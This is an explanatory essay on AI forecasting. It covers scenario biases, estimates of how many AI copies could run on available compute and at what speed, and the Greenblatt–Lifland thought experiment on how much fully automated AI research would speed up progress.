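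In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman showed that adding detail to a scenario can raise people's estimates of its probability when it should lower them. In a study of 245 students, one group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in the coming year that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other estimated the probability of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood. The second event is a case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Yet the average estimates were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake.

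Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions.

| Event in 1983 | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% |
| The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% |
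| Oil prices rise dramatically, and American consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so nobody directly contradicted themselves. A forecaster who had not thought of an invasion might reasonably raise the estimate after reading about one. But Tversky and Kahneman found the error in direct comparisons too. In a question about a man chosen at random for a health survey, 58% of students said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's age and a different man's heart attack, only 29% made the error. People were responding to the plausible link between age and heart disease, and a good scenario contains many such links.

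The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many errors of this kind disappear when researchers ask how many people out of 100 fit a description, instead of asking for a probability. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with this approach but not with Gigerenzer's attempt to discredit the original findings. The dispute suggests a simple precaution for forecasters. They can imagine 100 possible futures, count how many contain the event, and then count how many contain both the event and its supposed cause, which cannot be more than the first count.

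Tversky and Kahneman noted that scenarios can also make people underestimate an outcome that could happen in many separately unlikely ways, compared with an equally probable one reached through a chain of likely steps. Yudkowsky used a similar argument against Cotra's date, saying that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover a faster method first. Someone who pictured only one, slow route to AGI would miss this. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate a probability.

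### Safeguards

Writing predictions down prevents people from later adjusting them to fit events. For its 2026 forecasts, Planned Obsolescence chose five areas, such as video games and logistics. In each area, the author named one task they thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one they gave about a 20% chance. Naming two tasks shows how uncertain the author is, which a single prediction would hide. But five predictions at each level are too few to show whether the 80% estimates were accurate, since even if they were, all five would come true only about a third of the time.

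Conditional forecasts separate disagreements that a single forecast date combines. Two people may agree that a four-month doubling time would bring a horizon of 770 hours by February 2028, and disagree only about whether the doubling will continue. Each can then assign a probability to every row of the projection. If one gives 35% to the seven-month doubling, 30% to the four-month doubling, 10% to the 89-day doubling and 25% to the ceiling, that implies a 40% chance of a horizon above 500 hours. If the other gives the ceiling 50% and reduces the rest in proportion, the chance is about 27%.

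Using several scenarios also shows why an average can mislead. With the first person's probabilities, the average horizon in February 2028 is about 640 hours, while the median is only 130. More than half of the average comes from the 89-day doubling scenario, which that person gives a 10% chance. Farmer and Lafond forecast median costs partly because averages are so sensitive to extreme outcomes. A government can use the median to prepare for the most likely case, but it should also consider the 89-day scenario if it is preparing for a dangerous one.

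Considering several scenarios doesn't protect a forecast from an error in an assumption they all share. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini argues for wide margins of error because language models have shown no sign of slowing but could still hit an unexpectedly hard problem. Cotra tested her forecast with different inputs, yet gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. One critic pointed out that she had used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computing, though both were uncertain and could change over time. Using a range for each would have widened her forecast, especially where she knew least.

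Forecasters should also say what would change their minds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) claims that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic effectively debunked Ge and colleagues' paper on the day it appeared. One of those models, Opus 4.6, was strong evidence against the paper's simple sigmoid, but not against its two-part model, whose forecasts barely differed from METR's until July 2026. If both sides had agreed beforehand on a horizon and a date, readers would know which claim the new models had refuted.

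The chosen observation must differ measurably between the possibilities. In the projection from 12 hours, a seven-month doubling gives 39 hours after one year, and the curve with a ceiling gives 31. METR's results for a single model are often uncertain by a factor of two, so a measurement in February 2027 could not distinguish these two, though it could distinguish either from 210 hours. By February 2028, the seven-month doubling gives more than three times the horizon of the curve with a ceiling. A fair test would be to agree now that a horizon below 60 hours at that date would count against continued exponential growth. To run this test, METR would first need tasks that take people several weeks.

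## Estimating how many AI workers could run, and how fast

A time horizon describes one AI system working on one task. A company can run many copies of that system at once, so how much work the company gets done also depends on how many copies it runs and how fast each one works. Several writers have estimated both numbers from the computing power that AI companies have or are likely to have.

Educating a person takes about twenty years and produces one worker. Training a model is expensive, but it produces a large file of numbers, called weights, that developers can copy and run on any sufficiently powerful set of chips. Each copy has all the model's skills as soon as it starts. Copies can work day and night, and a company can make one run faster by giving it more chips. If developers teach one copy something useful, they can install the same change in all the others.

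In his forecast for 2030, Steinhardt estimates that a million copies of a model could learn in parallel, pool the changes to their weights and gain about 2,500 years of human experience a day. This figure measures only hours of experience, and a million separate conversations would not teach a model what a person learns by working on one problem for years.

### From chips to workers

The chips that train a model can run it afterwards. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at about four tokens to three words. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as generating one, so the amount of computing that trains a model on a trillion tokens could generate three trillion. Steinhardt calculated that training GPT-3 used enough computing to generate about 900 billion tokens. He estimates that people think at 500 tokens a minute, so one person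 would need 3,400 years to think that many. That much computing could therefore run 3,400 copies of GPT-3 at human speed for a year.

The general calculation has two steps:

human-speed workers = computing power set aside ÷ computing power per human-speed worker

copies = human-speed workers ÷ serial speed

Computing power is usually measured in Nvidia H100 chips, with a newer, faster chip counting as more than one. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland describe a thought experiment in which an AI company with 10 million H100s has automated its own research. The company uses one fifth of its chips, or 2 million, to run AI researchers. A researcher working at human speed needs one fifth of a chip, so the company can run 10 million of them. It could instead run 200,000 copies at a serial speed of 50, meaning each works 50 times as fast as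 one person and uses ten chips.

The estimate of a fifth of a chip per worker is the least certain of these numbers. Each task could need 100 times as much computing power, for example if the AI has to reason at great length to get anything right.

| | Greenblatt and Lifland's figures | 100 times more computing per task |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per human-speed worker | 0.2 | 20 |
| Human-speed workers | 10 million | 100,000 |
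| Copies at 50 times human speed | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Chips per copy at that speed | 10 | 1,000 |

The second step of the calculation treats the speed and number of copies as interchangeable, but speeding up each copy by spreading the model over more chips reduces total output. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve hundreds of users at once. A company therefore gets the most output from its chips by serving many users slowly.

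Steinhardt estimates that cutting total output by a factor of k makes each copy k² times faster, which leaves only 1/k³ as many copies. Going from 5 to 125 times human speed would cut total output to a fifth and the number of copies to 1/125. By this rule, 1.8 million copies at the lower speed would become 14,400 at the higher one. Steinhardt gives 360,000 because he divided by 5 instead of 125. Greenblatt and Lifland's figure of a fifth of a chip per copy is for fast copies, so their company could run more than 10 million workers if it ran them slowly.

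### Published estimates

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) started from Cotra's report on biological anchors. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 operations and that running it would take 10^14 operations a second. The operations used for training would therefore be enough to run it for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. He concluded that whoever trained the system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Cotra's central estimate of the computation needed to run the AI was ten times higher than his, and would have given about 30 million copies.

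Steinhardt assumed a training run of 10^28 operations in 2030, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3's. Developers usually divide extra computing between a larger model and more training data, so the data would grow only by a factor of about 180, the square root of 33,000. The work a company can get by running the model with its training computing grows with the data, because a larger model also needs more computing to run. GPT-3 was about four times larger than it should have been for the computing used to train it, and correcting this raises the estimate further, to about 2.5 million years of work. Steinhardt lowered it to 1.8 million because developers may run short of good text. He thought there was an even chance that the true figure would lie between 400,000 and 10 million.

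Karnofsky's figure is about 170 times Steinhardt's, mostly because he assumed a training run 100 times larger. Steinhardt notes this difference and says he would expect closer to 18 million copies even with the larger run, because models from larger training runs usually need more compute to run.

Both methods give a total amount of work, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on how many chips the company has. Steinhardt assumes that the training run lasts no more than 1.2 years, which implies enough chips for at least 1.5 million copies at human speed. He also says that copies running at five times human speed could finish the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. But with chips for 1.5 million human-speed copies, that work would take 1.2 years however fast each copy ran, so finishing in 2.4 months would require six times as many chips.

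In 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says the resources used to train a model that capable could run millions of copies of it, each absorbing information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks this matches the expected size of computing clusters by about 2027. At those speeds, two million copies would do the work of 20 million to 200 million people. At Greenblatt and Lifland's figure of a fifth of an H100 per worker, that would take 4 million to 40 million H100s.

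In *AI 2027*, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of its best model in March 2027. The scenario treats them as equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times faster, or 1.5 million at normal speed. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, one of the scenario's supporting documents, explains that "30 times" means the work takes a thirtieth of the time. The model doesn't necessarily think 30 times as fast.

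In *Compute Forecast*, another supporting document, Dean (2025) expects much more by the end of 2027. The leading company will then have the equivalent of 15 million to 20 million H100s and use 6% of them to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That is about one H100 equivalent per copy, a tenth of what Greenblatt and Lifland allow. Dean assumes that much better algorithms and chips designed for running models will make this possible.

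| Source | Computing power assumed | Copies and speed | Equivalent human-speed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 10^30 operations in total | Several hundred million at human speed, for a year | Several hundred million |
| Steinhardt | 10^28 operations in total | 360,000 at 5 times, for a year | 1.8 million |
| Amodei | A training cluster of about 2027 | Millions at 10 to 100 times | Tens to hundreds of millions |
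| *AI 2027*, March 2027 | Part of the leading company's chips | 200,000, equal to 50,000 people at 30 times | 1.5 million |
| Dean, end of 2027 | 6% of 15–20 million H100s | 1 million at 50 times | 50 million |
| Greenblatt and Lifland | A fifth of 10 million H100s | 200,000 at 50 times | 10 million |

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, also wrote of "hundreds of millions" of AGIs. These estimates are less independent than they look. Greenblatt and Lifland say their numbers are basically those of *AI 2027*, which Lifland co-wrote, although Greenblatt gets similar numbers in his own estimate. Karnofsky relied on Cotra's report, and Steinhardt's calculation has the same structure as hers.

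### How much computing power a worker needs

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried to estimate the number of AI workers from OpenAI's operations. They put the computing power it used to run its models at about 480,000 H100s, and its output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. They then converted tokens into workers in two ways.

The first estimate treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. A person thinks roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI could deploy 80 million AI workers. The second estimate uses METR's tasks, on which GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. That is 3 to 33 times as many tokens as the person would think in that hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

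Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by the 10^15 operations a second that a human brain may perform, which gave about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures show a difference of about 60 times.

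Epoch AI's central estimate implies 0.2 H100-hours for each hour of human work, which matches Greenblatt and Lifland's figure of a fifth of a chip per worker. The match is weak support because Epoch AI's interval implies anything from 0.005 to 3.6 H100-hours. The match also depends on what counts as a worker. Greenblatt and Lifland say their 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock. Ten chips running for 24 hours would then replace 50 eight-hour days, which is 0.6 H100-hours per hour of human work. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates about 0.5 H100-hours for expert work that models can already do.

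*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the entire world could run 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026, fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. But it assumes that each worker produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second, which is 12 times as fast as Steinhardt's figure for human thought. One of its three methods also divides AI companies' revenue by the price of those tokens, which measures how much work customers are paying for rather than how much the chips could do.

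The main disagreement is therefore about how many tokens a model needs to do an hour of human work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* describes this number as poorly measured. It probably also varies greatly between jobs. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would think while translating it, but it may use a million to fix a bug.

### How fast one copy works

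Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives recent speeds of 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7, and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a person thinks at 500 tokens a minute, or about eight a second, these models are roughly four to seven times as fast. In April 2023, GPT-4 was about as fast as a person. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with an even chance of a value between 0.5 and 20 times, and leading models have already reached that speed.

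These models are still much slower than the higher estimates. Greenblatt and Lifland's 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock. Without that factor, it is about 17-fold, or about 140 tokens a second. Dean's copies think at 500 words a second, 11 to 22 times as fast as the three models. However, companies choose the speeds at which they serve their models. Epoch AI regards 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest that users find acceptable, and serving many people at that speed is cheaper than serving a few people quickly.

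Estimates of human thinking speed are also uncertain. Steinhardt took his figure of 380 words a minute from research on how fast people think in brief flashes of words. When researchers expand those flashes into full sentences, the rate is about 4,200 words a minute, and by that measure current models think more slowly than people.

Time to finish a task is a better measure, and by it the agents METR tested were usually several times faster than people when they succeeded. A task that takes a person an hour would take GPT-5 between 42 minutes and seven hours if it had to write 100,000 to 1 million tokens one after another at 40 tokens a second. But many of those tokens are probably text the model reads, which is far quicker than writing. Epoch AI models a typical request in agentic programming as 25,000 tokens read and 1,000 written.

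Faster thinking does not shorten the time an agent spends waiting. Amodei notes that the physical world, or the software a model uses, may limit its speed. If a tenth of a job consists of waiting for programs to run, a copy that does everything else 50 times faster will finish the whole job only about 8.5 times faster. Steinhardt also expected that models in 2030 would need a person to reset or redirect them after doing several days' worth of human work. A copy working at five times human speed would reach that point every several hours, so it could sit idle overnight if its manager had gone home.

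### Chips, prices and long reasoning

The assumptions about chips in *AI 2027* have held up well, though its chip count was somewhat too high. The scenario imagined that the leading company would have 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts of power in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (90% interval: 1.25 million to 2.2 million) and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of that year.

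OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it keeps quadrupling every year, OpenAI will pass Greenblatt and Lifland's figure of 10 million H100s in about April 2027. If it triples every year instead, OpenAI will pass that figure in the summer of 2027. If each human-speed AI worker needs a fifth of a chip, a fifth of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run 1.7 million workers, or 17,000 if every task needed 100 times as much computing.

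Karnofsky's training run is further away. At 10^15 operations a second, an H100 running nonstop would do about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year, so 10^30 operations would take 32 million H100-years. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would have needed 18 years for that run, and a little over two months for Steinhardt's run of 10^28 operations. Real training runs do not keep chips fully busy, so both would take longer in practice.

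The assumption that strong AI will be cheap to run is less certain. A model that reasons for a long time generates more tokens, and the computing resources needed for each token increase because the model has to refer back to everything it has read and written so far. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest widely installed generation, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000.

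At GPT-5's rate of 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work, 500 million tokens a second would support about 2 million to 18 million workers. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's supply of AI computing at the end of 2025. This estimate of workers is probably somewhat too low, because it divides the tokens the chips could write by a total that may also include tokens the model reads. Even so, with long inputs, the world's entire supply probably could not yet have run the hundreds of millions of workers in the highest estimates.

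There are already signs that harder work takes much more computing. According to the investor Tunguz, OpenAI's figures from September 2026 show that a 40-fold increase in spending on computing bought three times as many work-hours. If both numbers cover the same work, each hour cost about 13 times as much. This is a secondhand summary, and companies also spend more when they let agents make several attempts at once. Greenblatt and Lifland think that heavy use of computing during reasoning could mean fewer and slower AI researchers at first. Their figure of 200,000 copies applies after costs have had some time to fall.

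Whether a system is too expensive also depends on who is using it. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 for a task that would take a software engineer an hour, while the engineer earns $50 to $100. If the task needed 100 times as much computing, a customer paying the same price per token would pay $100 to $1,000, and hiring the engineer would usually be cheaper.

An AI company using its own chips would pay much less. Dean forecast that owning an H100-equivalent would cost about $20,000 in 2026. Over four years of constant use, that is 57 cents an hour, so a human-speed worker that needed 20 chips would cost about $11 an hour. The company would also forgo what customers would have paid to use the chips, which could be a lot in a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

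So long reasoning would probably limit the number of strong AI workers at first, without making them too expensive for the companies that build them. Even if tasks needed 100 times as much computing, Greenblatt and Lifland's company could run 100,000 human-speed workers on 10 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI companies had about 10,000 staff combined in 2025, not all of them researchers.

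The shortage might not last long. If a company's computing power quadrupled every year and nothing else changed, it could make up for a hundredfold increase in cost in a little over three years. But *AI 2027* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls about 50-fold a year. If the cost of running a strong system fell as fast while computing power kept quadrupling, the company could go from 100,000 human-speed workers to 10 million in less than a year. The estimate is based on abilities that AI already had, though, and a company might spend the savings on longer reasoning instead of more copies.

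## How much a very large AI workforce could achieve

A company with the equivalent of 10 million human researchers would probably not progress 2,500 times as fast as one with 4,000, because the researchers would have to share the chips they need for experiments and many would have the same ideas. Greenblatt and Lifland designed their thought experiment about slow corporations to help people judge how much such a workforce would speed up AI research.

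### Three companies with the same computing power

The thought experiment compares three imaginary AI companies that each use 10 million H100-years of computing but have very different amounts of labour. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
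| Their quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | The mix a leading company would have after hiring rapidly | All on a level with the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Person-years of work | 16 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research. Each of its 200,000 AI copies does 50 years of work in one calendar year. The company's 10 million chips don't speed up to match, so in each of those 50 years they do only as much computing as 200,000 chips would do in a normal year.

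Greenblatt asks how long NormalCorp would need to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. He counts only algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same chips. He guesses NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, so he thinks SlowCorp's handicaps would slow research at least tenfold.

AutomatedCorp has the same speed advantage over NormalCorp as NormalCorp has over SlowCorp, and a headcount advantage ten times as large. Greenblatt argues that anyone who agrees with him about SlowCorp should therefore expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is about 20 times as fast.

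The argument is against people who think both that SlowCorp would be crippled and that AutomatedCorp would be only a little faster than today's companies. They need to explain why returns to extra labour should run out at roughly the amount companies have now. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp can consistently expect AutomatedCorp to do only a little better.

A 20-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress would not speed up all AI progress 20-fold, because some progress comes from buying more chips. Greenblatt thinks if the speed-up were larger than 20-fold, AI would make at least three ordinary years of overall progress within one year. He assumes that the AI researchers arrive before 2032 and that nothing outside the company holds it back.

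Readers also have to ignore the story's implication that AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years training one model on 50,000 chips. The real company would have to do the same training in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the work can be split among that many.

The compute needed for one experiment shows how scarce chips would become. Greenblatt suggests that by then, training a model roughly as good as GPT-4 might take only 15,000 H100-hours, or about a week on 100 chips. If each company used all its chips for this, it could train about 5.8 million such models. Each NormalCorp employee would get four a day, while each AutomatedCorp researcher would get one every 20 months of its own time.

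### Whether the two steps are comparable

The larger a workforce is, the more effort it loses to coordination and duplicated work. Economists often allow for this by assuming that n times as many workers achieve n^a times as much, with a below 1. Greenblatt compensates by giving AutomatedCorp 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp, but SlowCorp only a fifth as many. The two differences in workforce size are equivalent if a is 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3. Under these assumptions, AutomatedCorp's extra workers only about triple its output, and most of its advantage comes from their speed.

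A commenter on the essay warned that 1,000 research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt answered that even an exponent of 0.4, about the harshest he had heard of, would make 50 times as many workers as valuable as a fivefold increase in speed. The essay itself uses a lower exponent, 0.3, which discounts extra workers more heavily.

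A week may also be too short for people to do anything useful. Researchers need time to settle into a project, so they probably achieve more than 50 times as much in a year as in a week. Greenblatt admits that cutting a year to a week would hurt more than extending it to 50 years would help, and he suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks instead.

Talent raises a similar difficulty. SlowCorp lacks NormalCorp's best researchers, while everyone at AutomatedCorp is as good as they are. If a few outstanding researchers make most of the discoveries, losing them could slow progress more than having 200,000 of them would speed it up. Greenblatt could have balanced this by making AutomatedCorp's best researchers better than any human, but he wanted to stick to abilities readers can imagine.

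His most general argument for symmetry involves aliens who have as many chips as we do but work 50 times more slowly, and whose AI researchers are only as good as the median human one. Their ordinary companies would look like SlowCorp to us. An alien sceptic might say that much faster researchers would hardly speed up progress, but anyone who thinks SlowCorp would make much slower progress than a normal human company has to conclude that the alien is wrong. Human sceptics make the same claim about AutomatedCorp, and without evidence about where humans fall on the scale of researcher speed and skill, they have no better grounds for it than the alien does.

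The argument works only against sceptics who lack such evidence. A person who understood exactly what drives AI research might know that companies already use their chips almost as well as anyone could. Greenblatt doubts that people could learn this without experiments that vary the amount of labour. But how companies divide their spending between staff and chips may already provide some evidence about it.

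### When chips become the scarce input

The strongest objection to the symmetry is that companies have already balanced labour against computing power. If another dollar spent on chips brought more progress than another dollar on salaries, a sensible company would buy more chips until both brought the same progress. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. A field produces far less wheat with 100 times less water, but hardly any more with 100 times more.

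A simple production function shows when the objection succeeds. If C is computing power and L is labour, both equal to 1 at NormalCorp, let research output be

Y = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The equal weights are a simplification, though The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, fairly close to an even split. The number ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L, so more labour always helps. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* notes that earlier studies of this question used the same type of function.

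All three companies have the same C. Ignoring differences in talent and coordination losses, SlowCorp has 1/250 as much labour as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much as NormalCorp.

| Elasticity | SlowCorp compared with NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp compared with NormalCorp | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 times less output | 2 times more | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 61 times less | 4.7 times more | 5 times |
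| 1 | 16 times less | 50 times more | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a person can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be crippled and that AutomatedCorp would only double NormalCorp's progress. At an elasticity of 1, NormalCorp has balanced its spending just as well, but AutomatedCorp makes 50 times as much progress as NormalCorp. So balanced spending does not defeat Greenblatt's argument by itself. The objection also requires researchers to be poor substitutes for chips.

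With Greenblatt's parallelization exponents, NormalCorp has about 154 times as much effective labour as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 162 times as much as NormalCorp. At an elasticity of 1, SlowCorp achieves a twelfth as much as NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp 13 times as much, close to his minimum of ten. To reach his best guess of 20 without counting the difference in talent, labour would need a weight of about 0.6 instead of 0.5.

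Greenblatt has two replies to the objection. The computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and 2025. He argues that if research went well only within a narrow range of chips per person, the industry would have left that range long ago. He also points out that companies can't buy researchers who work 50 times faster at any price, so their current spending doesn't show what such researchers would be worth.

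One commenter objected that the scarce input might be experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones. Leading models grew along with the supply of chips, so companies may not be able to run many more of these experiments than they could in 2012. In that case, the ten-million-fold growth shows little about what happens when such experiments become scarce relative to researchers. Greenblatt replied that AI researchers could work on smaller models. He estimated that training a model with a thousandth of the computing power would set a company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which very fast researchers might soon make up. The commenter thought this plausible but doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on systems like GPT-2, which would have been too weak to show whether the idea worked.

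Evidence about the elasticity is thin. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but its two models disagreed. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which it says would be enough to stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this argument in detail.

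The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) reports a still lower figure in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, where estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields imply an elasticity of about 0.5 for the median field. But these estimates come from comparing the people on research teams, and chips may substitute for people more or less easily than people substitute for each other. If either figure held for AI research, AutomatedCorp would be two to five times as fast as NormalCorp, well short of Greenblatt's guess. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is poor and that it can't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

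Commenters also questioned the intuition that SlowCorp would be crippled. SlowCorp could not finish a normal training run in its week, and researchers used to 2,500 chips each would have little idea what to do with 625,000. One commenter concluded that SlowCorp is held back both by a lack of labour and by methods that suit companies with far more of it. AutomatedCorp has plenty of labour, but it has no advantage that corresponds to SlowCorp's unsuitable methods. The fair comparison would be a SlowCorp from a world where researchers had always been this scarce. Its industry would have learned to finish training runs in a day and to automate much of the choice of settings. The commenter expected this company to be far faster than the original SlowCorp, but could not guess by how much.

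Another reader changed the schedule instead, so that SlowCorp's employees come in for one four-hour session a year over 50 years while 200,000 chips run the whole time. Each employee works 200 hours in total, not much more than the 168 hours in a week, but the reader thought they would get a lot more done. Greenblatt pointed out that his instructions exclude advantages of this kind. The reader agreed in principle but found them impossible to ignore.

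Greenblatt's lower limit for AutomatedCorp comes from his guess about SlowCorp, so these revisions are important. If a well-adapted SlowCorp were only three times slower than NormalCorp, the same reasoning would suggest a threefold speed-up rather than a tenfold one. The thought experiment can show people that their intuitions conflict, or that they have been assuming a low elasticity without noticing, but it doesn't measure how much faster automated research would be.

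### Whether progress would keep accelerating

AutomatedCorp's initial speed-up could grow or fade. Better algorithms would let the company run more and better AI researchers on the same chips, but the easiest discoveries would run out. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares these forces using r, the number of times the capacity of AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, each doubling of capacity takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

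The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month, which Eth and Davidson chose as an illustration, and that twice as many researchers do twice as much.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 13-fold |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 46-fold |
| 1 | The same | 4,096-fold |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Unlimited after 3.4 months |

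The last result is impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. Progress could still be fast even while it slowed. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that the capacity of leading AI systems already grows about 64-fold a year from better software and more computing power combined, so even an r of 0.7 would give one more year of growth not far below that rate.

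Their estimates of r come from comparing how fast software improved with how fast research on it grew.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant field, but the estimate for that field could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is especially crude. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

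Eth and Davidson then raise the estimates to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training, and lower them to between 0.5 and 2, because all this progress happened while computing power was growing. Both adjustments are judgments, and the final range includes both a rapid acceleration and a steady slowdown. They still think an acceleration is reasonably likely. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, accounting for limited computing power reduces the returns about threefold, to below 1.

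Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of chips. As algorithms improve, each experiment needs less computing power. Small experiments can also sometimes replace large ones, since OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also find errors before starting an experiment and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. However, some past discoveries may have been easy only because new chips let people try methods at a scale nobody had explored. With a fixed supply of chips, AutomatedCorp would have no new scales to explore.

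Training also takes time. To an AI researcher working 50 times faster than a person, a two-month training run would seem to last more than eight years. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run, though less of the gain would then go into making models more capable. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Davidson estimates that the need to train new models would make it take up to three times as long to get from the first fully automated research to strongly superhuman AI.

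### What greater intelligence cannot speed up

In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He wanted to know which other inputs become the limit when intelligence is abundant. Jones turns this into a calculation for a research team with a fixed budget. If tasks depend on one another as strongly as in his median field, and AI becomes infinitely good at everything it can do, the rate of progress rises at most by a factor of

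1/q²

Here q is the share of today's research spending that goes to tasks AI can't do. Jones assumes a third of spending now goes to machines and other non-labour inputs and two thirds to people.

| What AI does infinitely well | q | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do today | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do today | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| That and a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
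| That and half of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
| That and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

An AI that is brilliant at a few tasks therefore achieves less than a merely good one that can do nearly all of them. Jones applies this to the millions of fast AI geniuses Amodei describes. If they could do at most half of human research tasks, they would not speed up progress tenfold, however clever they were.

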